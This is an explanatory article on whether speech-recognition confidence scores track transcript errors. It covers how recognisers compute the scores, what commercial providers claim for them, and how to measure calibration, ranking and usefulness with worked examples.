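# Speech recognition confidence scores: whether they track transcript errors, and their use for highlighting and error prediction

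## What a confidence score is and why people want one

Automatic speech recognition programs, called recognisers, convert speech into text and can often attach a number between 0 and 1 to each word. This number, the confidence score, is meant to express how likely the word is to be right. A word scored 0.98 should usually be right, while one scored 0.45 is probably worth checking against the audio. People who correct transcripts, read captions or build software that acts on speech would like such a score because recognisers still make mistakes, and these are hard to spot in the text.

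### From sound to words

Most current recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network maps audio to text. A well-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and many other products build on. The network converts a stretch of audio, up to 30 seconds in Whisper's case, into a series of numbers that represent the sounds. It then produces the text one token at a time. A common word such as "home" is typically one token, while a rare one such as "demyelination" is split into several. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, given the audio and the text so far, and the program usually keeps the most probable one. Many confidence scores are based on these probabilities.

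Engineers train such a network on years' worth of recordings paired with transcripts. The network learns how words sound and which words tend to follow which. When the audio is unclear, it fills the gap with words that tend to occur together, often producing a plausible phrase that nobody said.

### Counting the mistakes

Judging a transcript requires something to compare it with. A reference transcript is a human-checked version of what the speaker said. A program lines up the two texts word by word, and every mismatch is one of three types of error. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, illustrate them with a speaker who says "I was at home":

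- Substitution (a wrong word replaces the right one): "He was at home"
- Deletion (a word goes missing): "I was home"
- Insertion (an extra word appears): "I was not at home"

The word error rate (WER) is the sum of the three counts divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Each of these examples has one error against four reference words, so each has a WER of 25%, although only the missing "at" is harmless. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a test on police body-worn camera recordings with 84 substitutions, 27 insertions and 46 deletions. Those 157 errors against 484 reference words give a WER of 32.4%. Insertions add to the errors but not to the reference word count, so a very bad transcript can have a WER above 100%.

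Some mismatches are only differences of spelling or style. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of recognisers whose scoring program first removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" from both texts, and converts "zero" to "0". Without this kind of clean-up, a mismatch between "gonna" and "going to" counts as a mistake. Reference transcripts can also contain errors. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting a recogniser's output, and despite extensive phonetic training they missed several errors in the early rounds. These problems affect any test of confidence scores, because its "right" and "wrong" labels come from the same comparison.

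Users should expect very few errors on clean, read speech. According to Harrington and colleagues, the best system on the leaderboard on 25 November 2026 had an average WER of about 4.4%, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. In 2005 the best systems were at 20–30%. Cohere's (2026) figures for its Transcribe model show that the gap between easy and hard speech is wide even for a single recogniser. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 recognisers in conditions closer to daily use, on private recordings with human-checked references.

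| Speech | WER | Recogniser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.25% | Cohere Transcribe | Cohere |
| Meetings | 8.15% | Cohere Transcribe | Cohere |
| Company earnings calls | 10.84% | Cohere Transcribe | Cohere |
| Speech over music | 2.63–3.96% | ten leading systems | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Two-person conversation | 6.45–8.76% | ten leading systems | Ayllon and colleagues |
| English as a second language | 6.58–12.96% | ten leading systems | Ayllon and colleagues |
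| Speech over background noise | 12.46–19.51% | ten leading systems | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Police body-worn cameras | 32.44% | WhisperX | *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* |

The lowest error rates are probably a little too low, because they come from public test sets, which developers can train on, deliberately or not. Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in some public test recordings, and some models still output the missing words, which they could hardly have got from the audio. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the leaderboard's maintainers added private test sets in May 2026 for this reason, though the default average still leaves them out.

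### Why the mistakes are hard to see

When a speech recogniser makes a mistake, it usually produces a correctly spelled word in a more or less grammatical sentence, so nothing in the plain text marks the word as wrong. A spellchecker can't catch these errors the way it catches typing mistakes, which often produce non-words.

Harrington and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on about five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men with regional accents. Recording conditions were good, with a quiet room and a microphone for each man, but errors still made up around 10% of the transcripts. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. Some substitutions were obvious, such as "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi. But about half made sense in context, and 26.5% were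 of the most misleading kind, where the wrong words read well and sound similar to the right ones but change the meaning. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

The same recordings contained 69 stretches that the three researchers could not make out. The recogniser still output words for 57 of them, and it skipped the other twelve without marking a gap. A human transcriber would normally write "[unclear]" in such places, and a confidence score is in effect an attempt to get a similar warning from a machine.

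The usual safeguard against transcript errors is a human check, but reading a transcript while listening can prime people to hear the words on the page even when they are wrong. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrongly transcribed place names and pronouns, although the audio was good.

In medicine, a single wrong word can cause harm. Doctors in England increasingly use AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation and draft a note for the patient's record. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned about their errors in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). It had heard several stories of patients noticing mistakes that a health professional had missed, and pointed out that such mistakes may stay in the record if the patient misses them too. The Next Web's *AI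 scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes individual cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. Another dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which led the patient to believe they had a form of nerve damage that the test had not found.

These anecdotes give no error rate, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. But they do show why a warning mark is appealing. A doctor with thirty seconds to approve a note will not replay the whole consultation, but might replay two seconds of it if the drug name were underlined.

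They also show where such a mark would fail. The missing "null" left no word to carry a low score. A scribe's note is a summary that software writes from the transcript, so a doubtful word in the transcript can end up in a fluent sentence with no score. Harrington and colleagues note that, with some public-sector tools, people may check only the summary.

### An old idea on new machinery

Researchers were already proposing to highlight doubtful words around 2000. Recognisers then had separate parts: an acoustic model that related audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model that related sounds to spellings, and a language model that estimated which word sequences were likely. Designers could feed information from each part, such as the language model's score for a word, to a small classifier that estimated whether the word was right. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error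 Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) review this early work and find that the scores helped people correct text only a little, if at all. They add that these results may not carry over to end-to-end recognisers, which make fewer errors but compute confidence differently and tend towards overconfidence, meaning their scores are higher than the share of words that are right.

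Besides correction and captioning, developers use confidence scores to choose which automatic transcripts are good enough to train new models on and to search recordings for keywords. They also use them in spoken dialogue systems, where a low score can prompt the system to ask the caller to repeat something.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether confidence scores are any good is three separate questions, and much of the confusion about the scores comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

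Calibration is how closely the scores match how often words are right. If a recogniser gives 0.9 to a thousand words, about nine hundred of them should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank wrong words below right ones, whatever the actual numbers. Usefulness is whether a person or a program does a better job with the scores than without them.

Suppose a recogniser gets 100 words wrong in a 1,000-word transcript and gives every word a score of 0.9. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the words are right. But they have no discrimination, because identical scores can't help an editor find the errors. Another recogniser makes the same errors but gives every right word 0.99 and every wrong word 0.97. A program that marks every word below 0.98 will find all 100 errors with no false alarms. However, anyone who reads these scores as probabilities will expect only about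 12 errors, and will think each wrong word is 97% likely to be right.

Which property matters depends on the job. Someone who wants to know roughly how many errors a transcript contains needs calibration, and could use the first recogniser. An editor who wants to mark individual words needs discrimination, and the scores' absolute values hardly matter once the editor has the right cut-off.

Accurate confidence scores are not necessarily useful. Marking "good monkey" as doubtful adds little, because any attentive reader would have stopped there, but marking "didn't" in "I didn't look at that" could help a great deal, because the sentence would read normally even if the word were wrong. Two sets of scores might therefore separate right words from wrong ones equally well but differ in usefulness, depending on which errors they catch. Each false alarm also takes time to check, and a reader who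 comes to rely on the marks may look less carefully at unmarked words. Usefulness also depends on the reader's situation, since an editor can replay the audio, whereas a deaf person following live captions learns from a mark that a word is doubtful but not what the speaker said. Scores too crude to pick out single words may still be good enough to separate recordings with better transcripts from those with worse ones.

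Real systems, too, can do better on one of the three properties and worse on another. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Amazon's scores averaged 0.98 with a WER of 8%, and IBM's averaged 0.87 with a WER of 15%. On these averages IBM's scores were closer to its actual accuracy, though the comparison is rough because WER also counts dropped words, which have no score. Amazon's scores were slightly better at ranking right words above wrong ones. A randomly chosen right word outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time for Amazon and 84% for IBM.

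Whisper was close behind at 83%, and the researchers used it to test whether marking doubtful words helps people correct transcripts. They asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper's German transcripts while listening to the audio once. The participants' corrections cut the WER by an average of 47% with no marks and 48% when doubtful words had a wavy red underline.

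## How a recogniser produces a score for each word

Older recognisers scored a word by comparing many possible transcripts of the whole sentence. End-to-end recognisers usually calculate the score from the probabilities they produced when choosing the word's tokens. Neither score is exactly the probability that the word is right.

### Competing words in a lattice

A recogniser with separate acoustic and language models first builds a lattice. This is a network in which each link is a possible word and each path from start to end is a possible sentence. The acoustic model supplies P(A|W), how well the audio A fits a sentence W, and the language model supplies P(W), how likely the sentence is in the first place. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total for all sentences in the lattice gives the probability of the sentence:

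P(W|A) = P(W) × P(A|W) / Σ P(W′) × P(A|W′)

The probability of a single word is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that contain it. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, give an example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The most probable sentence was "I do inside", at 0.16, with every word wrong. But seven less probable sentences had "doing" as the second word, and their probabilities added up to 0.49, against 0.29 for "do". Choosing the most probable word in each position produces "by doing fine", which has only one error.

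In a real lattice the competing sentences differ in length, so their words don't line up neatly. Mangu and colleagues' program first merges links that carry the same word at about the same time, adding up their probabilities. It then groups different words that compete for the same place. This produces a word confusion network, a row of slots that each hold a few alternatives, such as "sat" at 0.7 and "sad" at 0.2. Some paths may have no word at that point, and an empty entry takes their share, here 0.1, so that the probabilities in each slot sum to 1. The recogniser outputs the most probable entry in each slot and uses that entry's probability as the confidence score.

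Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, used the empty entries to mark places where a word might be missing. Most end-to-end scores can't be used this way.

Mangu and colleagues note that these scores tend to be too high, because a lattice contains only some of the possible sentences and the calculation gives all others zero probability. The scores also depend on a constant used to scale down the acoustic scores. Acoustic models treat neighbouring slices of sound as independent evidence although they are much alike, so without this correction a single path can receive nearly all the probability. The researchers divided the logarithms of the acoustic scores by 12 for their telephone recordings, a value they had tuned on separate data. Developers commonly added another model to turn the resulting scores into better estimates of correctness.

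### One prediction at a time

An end-to-end recogniser normally has no lattice. At each step, the network outputs a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a few thousand entries. The softmax function turns the raw scores s into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token) = exp(s of that token) / Σ exp(s of each token in the vocabulary)

Suppose there are only three tokens, with raw scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148, 20 and 3, and dividing each by the total gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the recogniser chooses the first token, its softmax probability of 0.87 is the token's confidence score.

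All common end-to-end designs use this formula, but they apply it at different points:

- An attention decoder, the design used in Whisper, makes one softmax calculation for each token of text, based on the audio and the text so far.
- A CTC model (connectionist temporal classification) makes one for each short slice of audio, called a frame, without looking at its output for other frames. It can also output a "blank", meaning no new token. The program then merges repeated tokens and removes the blanks, so one token in the transcript may have several scores to combine.
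- A transducer also moves through the audio frame by frame and outputs blanks, but it takes the text so far into account. Each token in the transcript comes from a single softmax calculation.

*Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022) leaves blanks out of the word score because including them would mix in information about tokens that are not in the transcript.

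### From tokens to words

Users want scores for words, so the program has to combine the token scores. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with scores of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.95. Four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Word score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.80 | Score of the weakest token |
| Mean | 0.91 | Average token score |
| Product | 0.75 | Model's probability for the whole sequence of tokens, given the earlier text |
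| Last token | 0.95 | Score of the final token, given the ones before it |

An editor who checks every word scoring below 0.85 would check this word under the minimum or product rule, but not under the other two. A threshold that works for one recogniser may therefore fail for another, even if both use the same network.

The product of a word's token probabilities has the clearest meaning, because multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it gives the probability of the full sequence. It also lowers the scores of long words, so ten tokens at 0.97 each give a score of 0.74. This is not necessarily a flaw, since long words are more often wrong. When Laptev and Ginsburg ran a CTC model on clean audiobooks, it misrecognised 1.1% of words with one or two tokens and 5.5% of words with more than six.

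In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) prefer the mean of the token scores, which does not depend on word length and represents the expected share of correct tokens. But one wrong token makes the whole word wrong, and the mean can still be high if the other tokens score well. *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) found that the minimum and the product were significantly better than the mean at ranking right words above wrong ones on four English test sets, though the differences were small. On clean audiobooks, a randomly chosen right word outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time with the product or the minimum, and 81% with the mean. On sentences that volunteers recorded for Common Voice, it did so 65% of the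 time with the product, 63% with the minimum and 61% with the mean.

Using the last token's score as the word's score makes little sense for raw softmax probabilities, because once a recogniser has output "demyelin", the ending "ation" is almost certain, whether or not the speaker said the word. The rule comes from trained confidence models. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for RNN Transducers* (Wang, Soltau and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design in which such a model learns to output its estimate for the whole word at the final token.

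Some software returns log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The exponential of a log-probability is the original probability, so −0.22 corresponds to 0.80. Adding up the log-probabilities of a word's tokens and taking the exponential of the sum gives the product of their probabilities.

### Scores from the whole distribution

The softmax probability of the chosen token does not show how the remaining probability is spread. A token at 0.60 might have one alternative at 0.40, or a hundred at 0.004 each. In the second case, the probabilities give much less indication of which alternative might be right. Entropy measures this spread, and Laptev and Ginsburg turn it into scores between 0 and 1.

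Their simplest version uses Gibbs entropy. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a probability p for each, the score is

F = 1 + (Σ p × ln p) / ln V

A confidence score based on normalised entropy is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, a token with a softmax probability of 0.60 scores 0.90 if a single rival has the remaining 0.40, but 0.64 if a hundred rivals share it equally.

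The second version uses Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable number α:

F = (V^(1−α) − Σ p^α) / (V^(1−α) − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Gibbs score. When α is smaller, improbable tokens count for more. At the researchers' preferred value of 1/3, for example, a probability of 0.001 contributes its cube root, 0.1, to the sum. This helps with recognisers that give nearly every chosen token a probability close to 1, because the small probabilities left for the other tokens may be the only sign of uncertainty.

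Laptev and Ginsburg got the best results by also changing the scale. They took the Tsallis entropy H = (Σ p^α − 1) / (1 − α) and its largest possible value M, and calculated

F = (e^(−H) − e^(−M)) / (1 − e^(−M))

With α at 1/3 and the same vocabulary, a token with a softmax probability of 0.99 scores 0.73 if one other token has the remaining 0.01, and 0.22 if ten others share it equally. This setting spreads the scores over most of the range between 0 and 1, which gives users more room to choose a threshold, but a score of 0.22 does not mean the token has a 22% chance of being right.

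In tests on audiobooks, these scores combined with the minimum rule detected errors 1.5 to 4 times as well as the product of softmax probabilities, measured by the area under a curve similar to a precision-recall curve for errors. But entropy alone may not explain the gain. Oneață and colleagues found that a plain entropy score did worse than the top token's probability on three of their four test sets and about equally well on the fourth. They recommended entropy only with temperature scaling, which makes the softmax probabilities less extreme. A small α has a similar effect, so much of the benefit probably comes from softening the probabilities.

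Both researchers worked at NVIDIA, which offers the scores in its speech toolkit NeMo. NVIDIA suggests 1/3 as the default for α, but users may need to tune it. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) used Tsallis scores to guide a language model that corrected transcripts. The best value of α varied with the recogniser and the test set.

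### Why the score is not the chance of being right

Attention decoders and transducers score each token as if the text before it were correct, so a mistake can distort the scores that follow. For example, a recogniser that has written "good" for the start of "Gurmukhi" might give "monkey" a high score because it fits both the remaining sounds and the word "good". It could also give a correct word a low score because the word does not fit the earlier mistake.

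A softmax score doesn't take later words into account. If a speaker says "I did look at that, and I liked it", the words "I liked it" make it unlikely that the second word was "didn't", but the recogniser scores that word before it writes the rest of the sentence. In a lattice, the probability of a word comes from complete paths, which include the words that follow.

Another problem is that the model may divide its probability among several acceptable answers. If it gives 0.50 to "okay" and 0.45 to "OK", the two spellings have a combined probability of 0.95, but the word it outputs scores only 0.50. Probability can also be split within a single spelling, because a recogniser can often build the same word from different sequences of tokens. Wang and colleagues give the example of "lovely", which could be "lov" and "ely" or "lo", "ve" and "ly". The usual word score counts only the sequence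 the recogniser chose. A confusion network partly avoids this problem by adding the probabilities of links that carry the same word.

Training tends to push scores in the opposite direction. At each step, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. In the earlier example with raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first token has a probability of 0.87, so if it is correct the penalty is 0.14. Doubling the raw scores to 10, 6 and 2 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02, even though the network still chooses the same token. As Wang and colleagues point out, training can therefore keep making the probabilities more extreme after the transcripts have stopped improving. On new speech, such a network may give a wrong token a very high probability.

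The researchers suspect that the way a transducer learns from text adds to the problem. During training, it is given the correct earlier words from the reference transcript, but in use it works from its own output, including its mistakes. It may therefore learn to rely too much on the earlier text. To test this, the researchers randomly hid some of the earlier text during training, with a probability of 0.2. The transcripts were no less accurate and the scores became better at finding errors, but a standard measure of how informative the scores are did not improve.

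A word's softmax score also doesn't account for the words that follow it, even when they affect whether the recogniser chooses that word. Many recognisers use beam search because always taking the most probable next token can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and compares their total scores as they grow. Suppose "their" has a probability of 0.55 and "there" has 0.40. If the best next word has a probability of 0.30 after "their" but 0.90 after "there", the two-word totals are 0.17 and 0.36. Beam search chooses "there", but that word's softmax score remains 0.40.

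Jia and Van hamme show that a chosen token's rank limits its score. If the token ranks r-th among all tokens at its step, its softmax probability cannot exceed 1/r, because at least r − 1 other tokens have probabilities at least as high and all the probabilities sum to 1. A token ranked second can therefore never score above 0.50, and one ranked third never above 0.33, however strongly the rest of the sentence supports it. In their main recogniser, the beam search also uses a CTC score, which the attention decoder's softmax probability leaves out. They therefore give the rank to a trained confidence model as one of its inputs.

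Softmax scores can be too high for some words and too low for others in the same transcript. In tests, they are usually too high overall, but some words that beam search chose correctly have low scores.

### What commercial services say their scores mean

A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the final score, and the guarantees in the documentation vary. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, a reference page for developers, defines the confidence of a transcript as an estimate between 0 and 1, with higher numbers indicating a greater estimated likelihood that the words are correct. Google adds that the value is "not guaranteed to be accurate" and that users should not rely on always getting one. A value of 0.0 means that the service has set no score, so software that treats it as a real score would send even a correct transcript for review.

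Google's guide *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* describes the word score as "a value of accuracy". In its sample response for "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge", each word's score has eight decimal places, but the six words have only three different scores, ranging from 0.969 to 0.988. The scores may therefore be less precise than the decimal places suggest.

Chirp 3, Google's latest generation of multilingual speech models, does not support word-level confidence scores. Google warns in the documentation, *Chirp 3 Transcription*, that although the API returns a value, "it isn't truly a confidence score." A developer who switches from an older model could easily miss this, because the software would still receive a number.

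AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that a larger confidence score means a higher probability that the word or phrase matches what the speaker said. In its announcement *Amazon Transcribe supports word-level confidence scores for streaming transcription* (2021), AWS called the scores the service's "self-evaluations" and said that users should not confuse them with measurements of accuracy. AWS does not promise in either statement that 90% of the words scored 0.9 will be right.

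Some smaller providers say more about the calculation. AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* explains that the company computes the confidence score by combining softmax probabilities from the acoustic model with language model probabilities, so its customers should expect some of the problems described above. Soniox's *Confidence scores* says that the company returns a score for each token, which can be a word or part of one, so customers who need word scores may have to choose a rule for combining token scores.

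In *Understanding word confidence scores*, Deepgram makes the strongest claim, describing its scores as calibrated probabilities and saying that about 93% of words scored 0.93 would be correct. It gives no test results to support this, and it warns that the model can be "confidently wrong" when the customer selects the wrong language model or the speaker has a heavy accent that is rare in the training data. Deepgram also advises against comparing raw scores from different providers, since providers may define and adjust them differently.

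During live transcription, Deepgram's provisional scores may be lower for the newest words because the model has not yet processed the audio that follows, and the company recommends basing decisions only on final results. Google sets its transcript score for live speech only once a result is final.

Many services also give a single score for a longer passage, but they calculate it differently. AssemblyAI averages the word scores. Deepgram uses the median (the middle value when the scores are in order) for live transcription with its Nova-3 model. If nine words score 0.99 and a drug name scores 0.20, the average is 0.91 but the median is still 0.99. Deepgram therefore advises customers to check the scores of critical words separately.

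## How to test scores against a correct transcript

Anyone with recordings and careful transcripts of them can check a claim such as Deepgram's, that about 93% of the words scored 0.93 are correct. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide which words count as wrong and to choose measures that suit how the scores will be used.

### From transcript to labels

The test has five steps:

1. Run the recogniser on the recordings and save every word with its score.
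2. Normalise both texts, the same clean-up of capitals, punctuation and contractions that a WER test needs.
3. Align the two texts, pairing each output word with a reference word where possible.
4. Label an output word right if it matches its partner, and wrong if it is a substitution or an insertion.
5. Calculate how well the scores agree with the labels.

Programs usually align texts by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turn the reference into the output. The program fills in a table with a row for each reference word and a column for each output word. Each cell holds the lowest error count up to that pair of words, calculated from three neighbouring cells. A step down from the cell above adds a deletion, and a step across from the left adds an insertion. A diagonal step adds a substitution, or nothing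 if the two words match. The path with the fewest errors, traced back from the last cell, shows which words are aligned.

Suppose a speaker says "the scan showed null demyelination" and the recogniser writes "the scan shows demyelination okay". A sensible alignment gives these labels:

| Reference | Output | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | 0.99 | right |
| scan | scan | 0.98 | right |
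| showed | shows | 0.74 | wrong (substitution) |
| null | – | none | none (deletion) |
| demyelination | demyelination | 0.86 | right |
| – | okay | 0.61 | wrong (insertion) |

The missing "null" is the most serious of the three errors, but it gets no label because it has no score. Jia and Van hamme, Kuhn and colleagues, and Laptev and Ginsburg all left deletions out of their tests for this reason. Kuhn and colleagues dropped 7,489 of 394,348 word pairs this way.

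### How labels go wrong

Any harmless difference that normalisation doesn't remove is counted as an error. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives examples from a normaliser that many researchers use, the one OpenAI published with Whisper. It turns "10 a.m." into "10 a m" but leaves "10 am" as it is, so a perfect transcript can be scored as having two wrong words. It also turns "12:25" into "12 25" but "twelve twenty-five" into "1225".

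The same software does not convert numbers in languages other than English. To measure the effect, Kacprzak and Fraś took reference transcripts of Polish parliamentary speeches and compared a version with numbers written as digits to one with numbers written as words. Both versions were correct, but the WER between them was over 2%. It fell to zero when the researchers applied a number normaliser they had written for Polish.

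A normaliser can also favour one recogniser. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), warns that its normaliser may be too closely fitted to Whisper's peculiarities, because the team developed the two together. Normalisers can also inflate accuracy by stripping spelling distinctions, which makes different words look the same, according to *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark for African speech that mixes languages.

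Unlike calculating WER, testing confidence scores requires keeping each score with its word when the text is normalised. *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024) describes a program that splits "won't" into "will" and "not" but keeps a record of the original word. With such a record, both new words can be given the score of "won't". If the normaliser merges "twenty five" into "25", the tester must choose how to combine the two scores, such as by taking the lower one.

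Alignment can go wrong even when the texts are clean. In the example above, a program could also pair "null" with "demyelination" and "demyelination" with "okay". That makes three substitutions, so the WER is still 60%, but the correctly transcribed "demyelination" now counts as wrong. *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "some things are worth noting", transcribed as "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments have the minimum of five errors, and in five of those alignments the correct word "worth" counts as wrong. Standard software chooses arbitrarily among the 11.

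Several programs reduce this problem:

- The scoring program sclite, from the US standards institute NIST, gives an insertion or deletion a cost of 3 and a substitution a cost of 4. The sensible alignment of the scan sentence then costs 10 and the other one 12. The program can also align words by their start and end times.
- Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, settle ties by choosing the alignment with the most matching words, and then the one with the fewest wrong letters.
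- Borgholt and colleagues compare the texts letter by letter, and allow a reference word to correspond to part of an output word, so "some things" can line up with "something".

Kuhn and colleagues, who used ordinary edit distance, acknowledge that an error can cause a correct word nearby to be counted as wrong. They expect the effect to be very small because their dataset is large. But a large dataset only reduces chance variation, and would not remove a tendency to mislabel words next to errors.

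Some speech has more than one correct transcript, and some is too unclear to transcribe. NIST's format lets transcribers list alternatives, such as "what are" and "what're", and mark mumbled words as optional. Sedukhin and Kostin's format also has a wildcard for unclear speech, which matches any words. It makes sense to leave words that match a wildcard out of a test of confidence scores, since nobody knows whether they are right.

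The reference transcript also needs checking. Sedukhin and Kostin had one person transcribe 92 recordings and another verify the work. They still found many errors in the reference when they lined up the output of several recognisers and looked at the places where many of them seemed to make a mistake.

### The measures on one example

Suppose a recogniser outputs 1,000 words, and the labels and scores are as follows:

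| Words | Average score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 high-scoring | 0.98 | 864 | 36 | 96% |
| 100 low-scoring | 0.70 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All 1,000 | 0.952 | 914 | 86 | 91.4% |

To keep the calculations simple, assume that every word has exactly the average score of its group.

**Expected and maximum calibration error.** Both measures start from the gap between the average score and the share of right words in each group, or bin. If bin k contains n of the N words, with an average score c and a share a of right words, then

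ECE = Σ (n / N) × |c − a|

MCE = the largest |c − a| in any bin

The gaps here are 0.02 for the high-scoring words and 0.20 for the low-scoring ones. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, and the MCE is 0.20. Some researchers report these as percentages, 3.8% and 20%.

The ECE looks small because most words are in the high-scoring bin, where the gap is small. Jia and Van hamme therefore emphasise the MCE. On clean audiobooks, the softmax word scores in their test had an ECE of only 1.67% but an MCE of 17.91%. However, the MCE can be unreliable because it may come from very few words. In a bin of ten words that each have a 70% chance of being right, the share of right words will typically be off by about 14 percentage points through chance alone.

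Both figures also depend on the bins. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. Since most scores are above 0.9, most words fall into a single bin, where opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose half the words in that bin score 0.92 and are 98% right, while the other half score 0.98 and are 92% right. The average score and the share of right words are both 0.95, so the bin shows no calibration error, even though the higher-scoring words are right less often. Jia and Van hamme set the number and width of their bins from the data.

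Another limitation, Huo and colleagues point out, is that the ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, because its formula uses absolute values. A reliability diagram does show this, by plotting the share of correct words against the score for each bin.

**Normalised cross entropy.** NCE compares the scores with a simple alternative, which is to give every word the overall share of right words, here 0.914. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* sets out the calculation. With R right words and W wrong ones,

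H_base = −R × log₂(R / N) − W × log₂(W / N)

H_scores = −Σ log₂(c) over right words − Σ log₂(1 − c) over wrong words

NCE = (H_base − H_scores) / H_base

Each logarithm measures how surprising a label is, given the score. A correct word scored 0.98 adds 0.03 to H_scores, while a wrong word with the same score adds 5.6. In the example, H_base is 423 and H_scores is 341, so the NCE is about 0.19, which means the scores remove about a fifth of the uncertainty that remains when only the overall accuracy is known.

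A few very confident mistakes can sharply lower the NCE. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so NIST's software replaces a score of 1 with 0.9999999, and a wrong word with that score adds 23 to H_scores. If five of the 36 high-scoring wrong words had a score of 1 instead of 0.98, the NCE would drop from 0.19 to about −0.01, while the ECE would barely change. A score of 0 on a correct word has the same effect. Testers should therefore remove placeholder values, such as Google's 0.0 for a missing score, before calculating the NCE.

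**AUC.** This is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of wrong words that a threshold catches against the share of right words it marks by mistake, for every possible threshold. An equivalent definition compares every right word with every wrong word:

AUC = (pairs in which the right word scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (R × W)

The example has 914 × 86 = 78,604 pairs. The right word scores higher in 43,200 of them, and 33,604 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (43,200 + 16,802) / 78,604, or about 0.76.

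**Precision and recall** require a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, a program marks the 100 words that score below it, and 50 of those are wrong.

precision = wrong words marked / all words marked = 50 / 100 = 0.50

recall = wrong words marked / all wrong words = 50 / 86 = 0.58

An editor who checks every marked word will find that half of them are wrong, and will miss 36 of the 86 wrong words in the transcript. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.54 here.

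Labelling mistakes can change these results a lot. Suppose 20 of the 36 high-scoring errors are harmless spelling differences. With correct labels, 98.2% of the high-scoring words are right, very close to their score of 0.98. The ECE falls from 0.038 to 0.022 and recall rises from 0.58 to 0.76. Poor normalisation can make a recogniser look more overconfident than it is, because recognisers often give high scores to correct words whose spelling differs from the transcript's.

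Leaving out deletions, by contrast, makes the scores look better. If the recogniser also dropped 40 words, there would be 126 errors in total, and the marks would catch 50 of them, a recall of 0.40.

### Better calibration without better ranking

Replacing the score of 0.98 with 0.96 and the score of 0.70 with 0.50 makes each score equal the share of correct words in its group. For comparison, every word in the last column has a score of 0.914.

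| Measure | Original scores | Adjusted scores | Every word 0.914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| MCE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| NCE | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.086 if all words are marked |
| Recall | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 if all words are marked, otherwise 0 |

The adjustment removes the calibration error. It also lowers H_scores from 341 to 318, which raises the NCE. AUC, precision and recall do not change, because the same 100 words still have the lowest scores. The estimated number of errors rises from 48 with the original scores to 86 with the adjusted ones, which is the true number.

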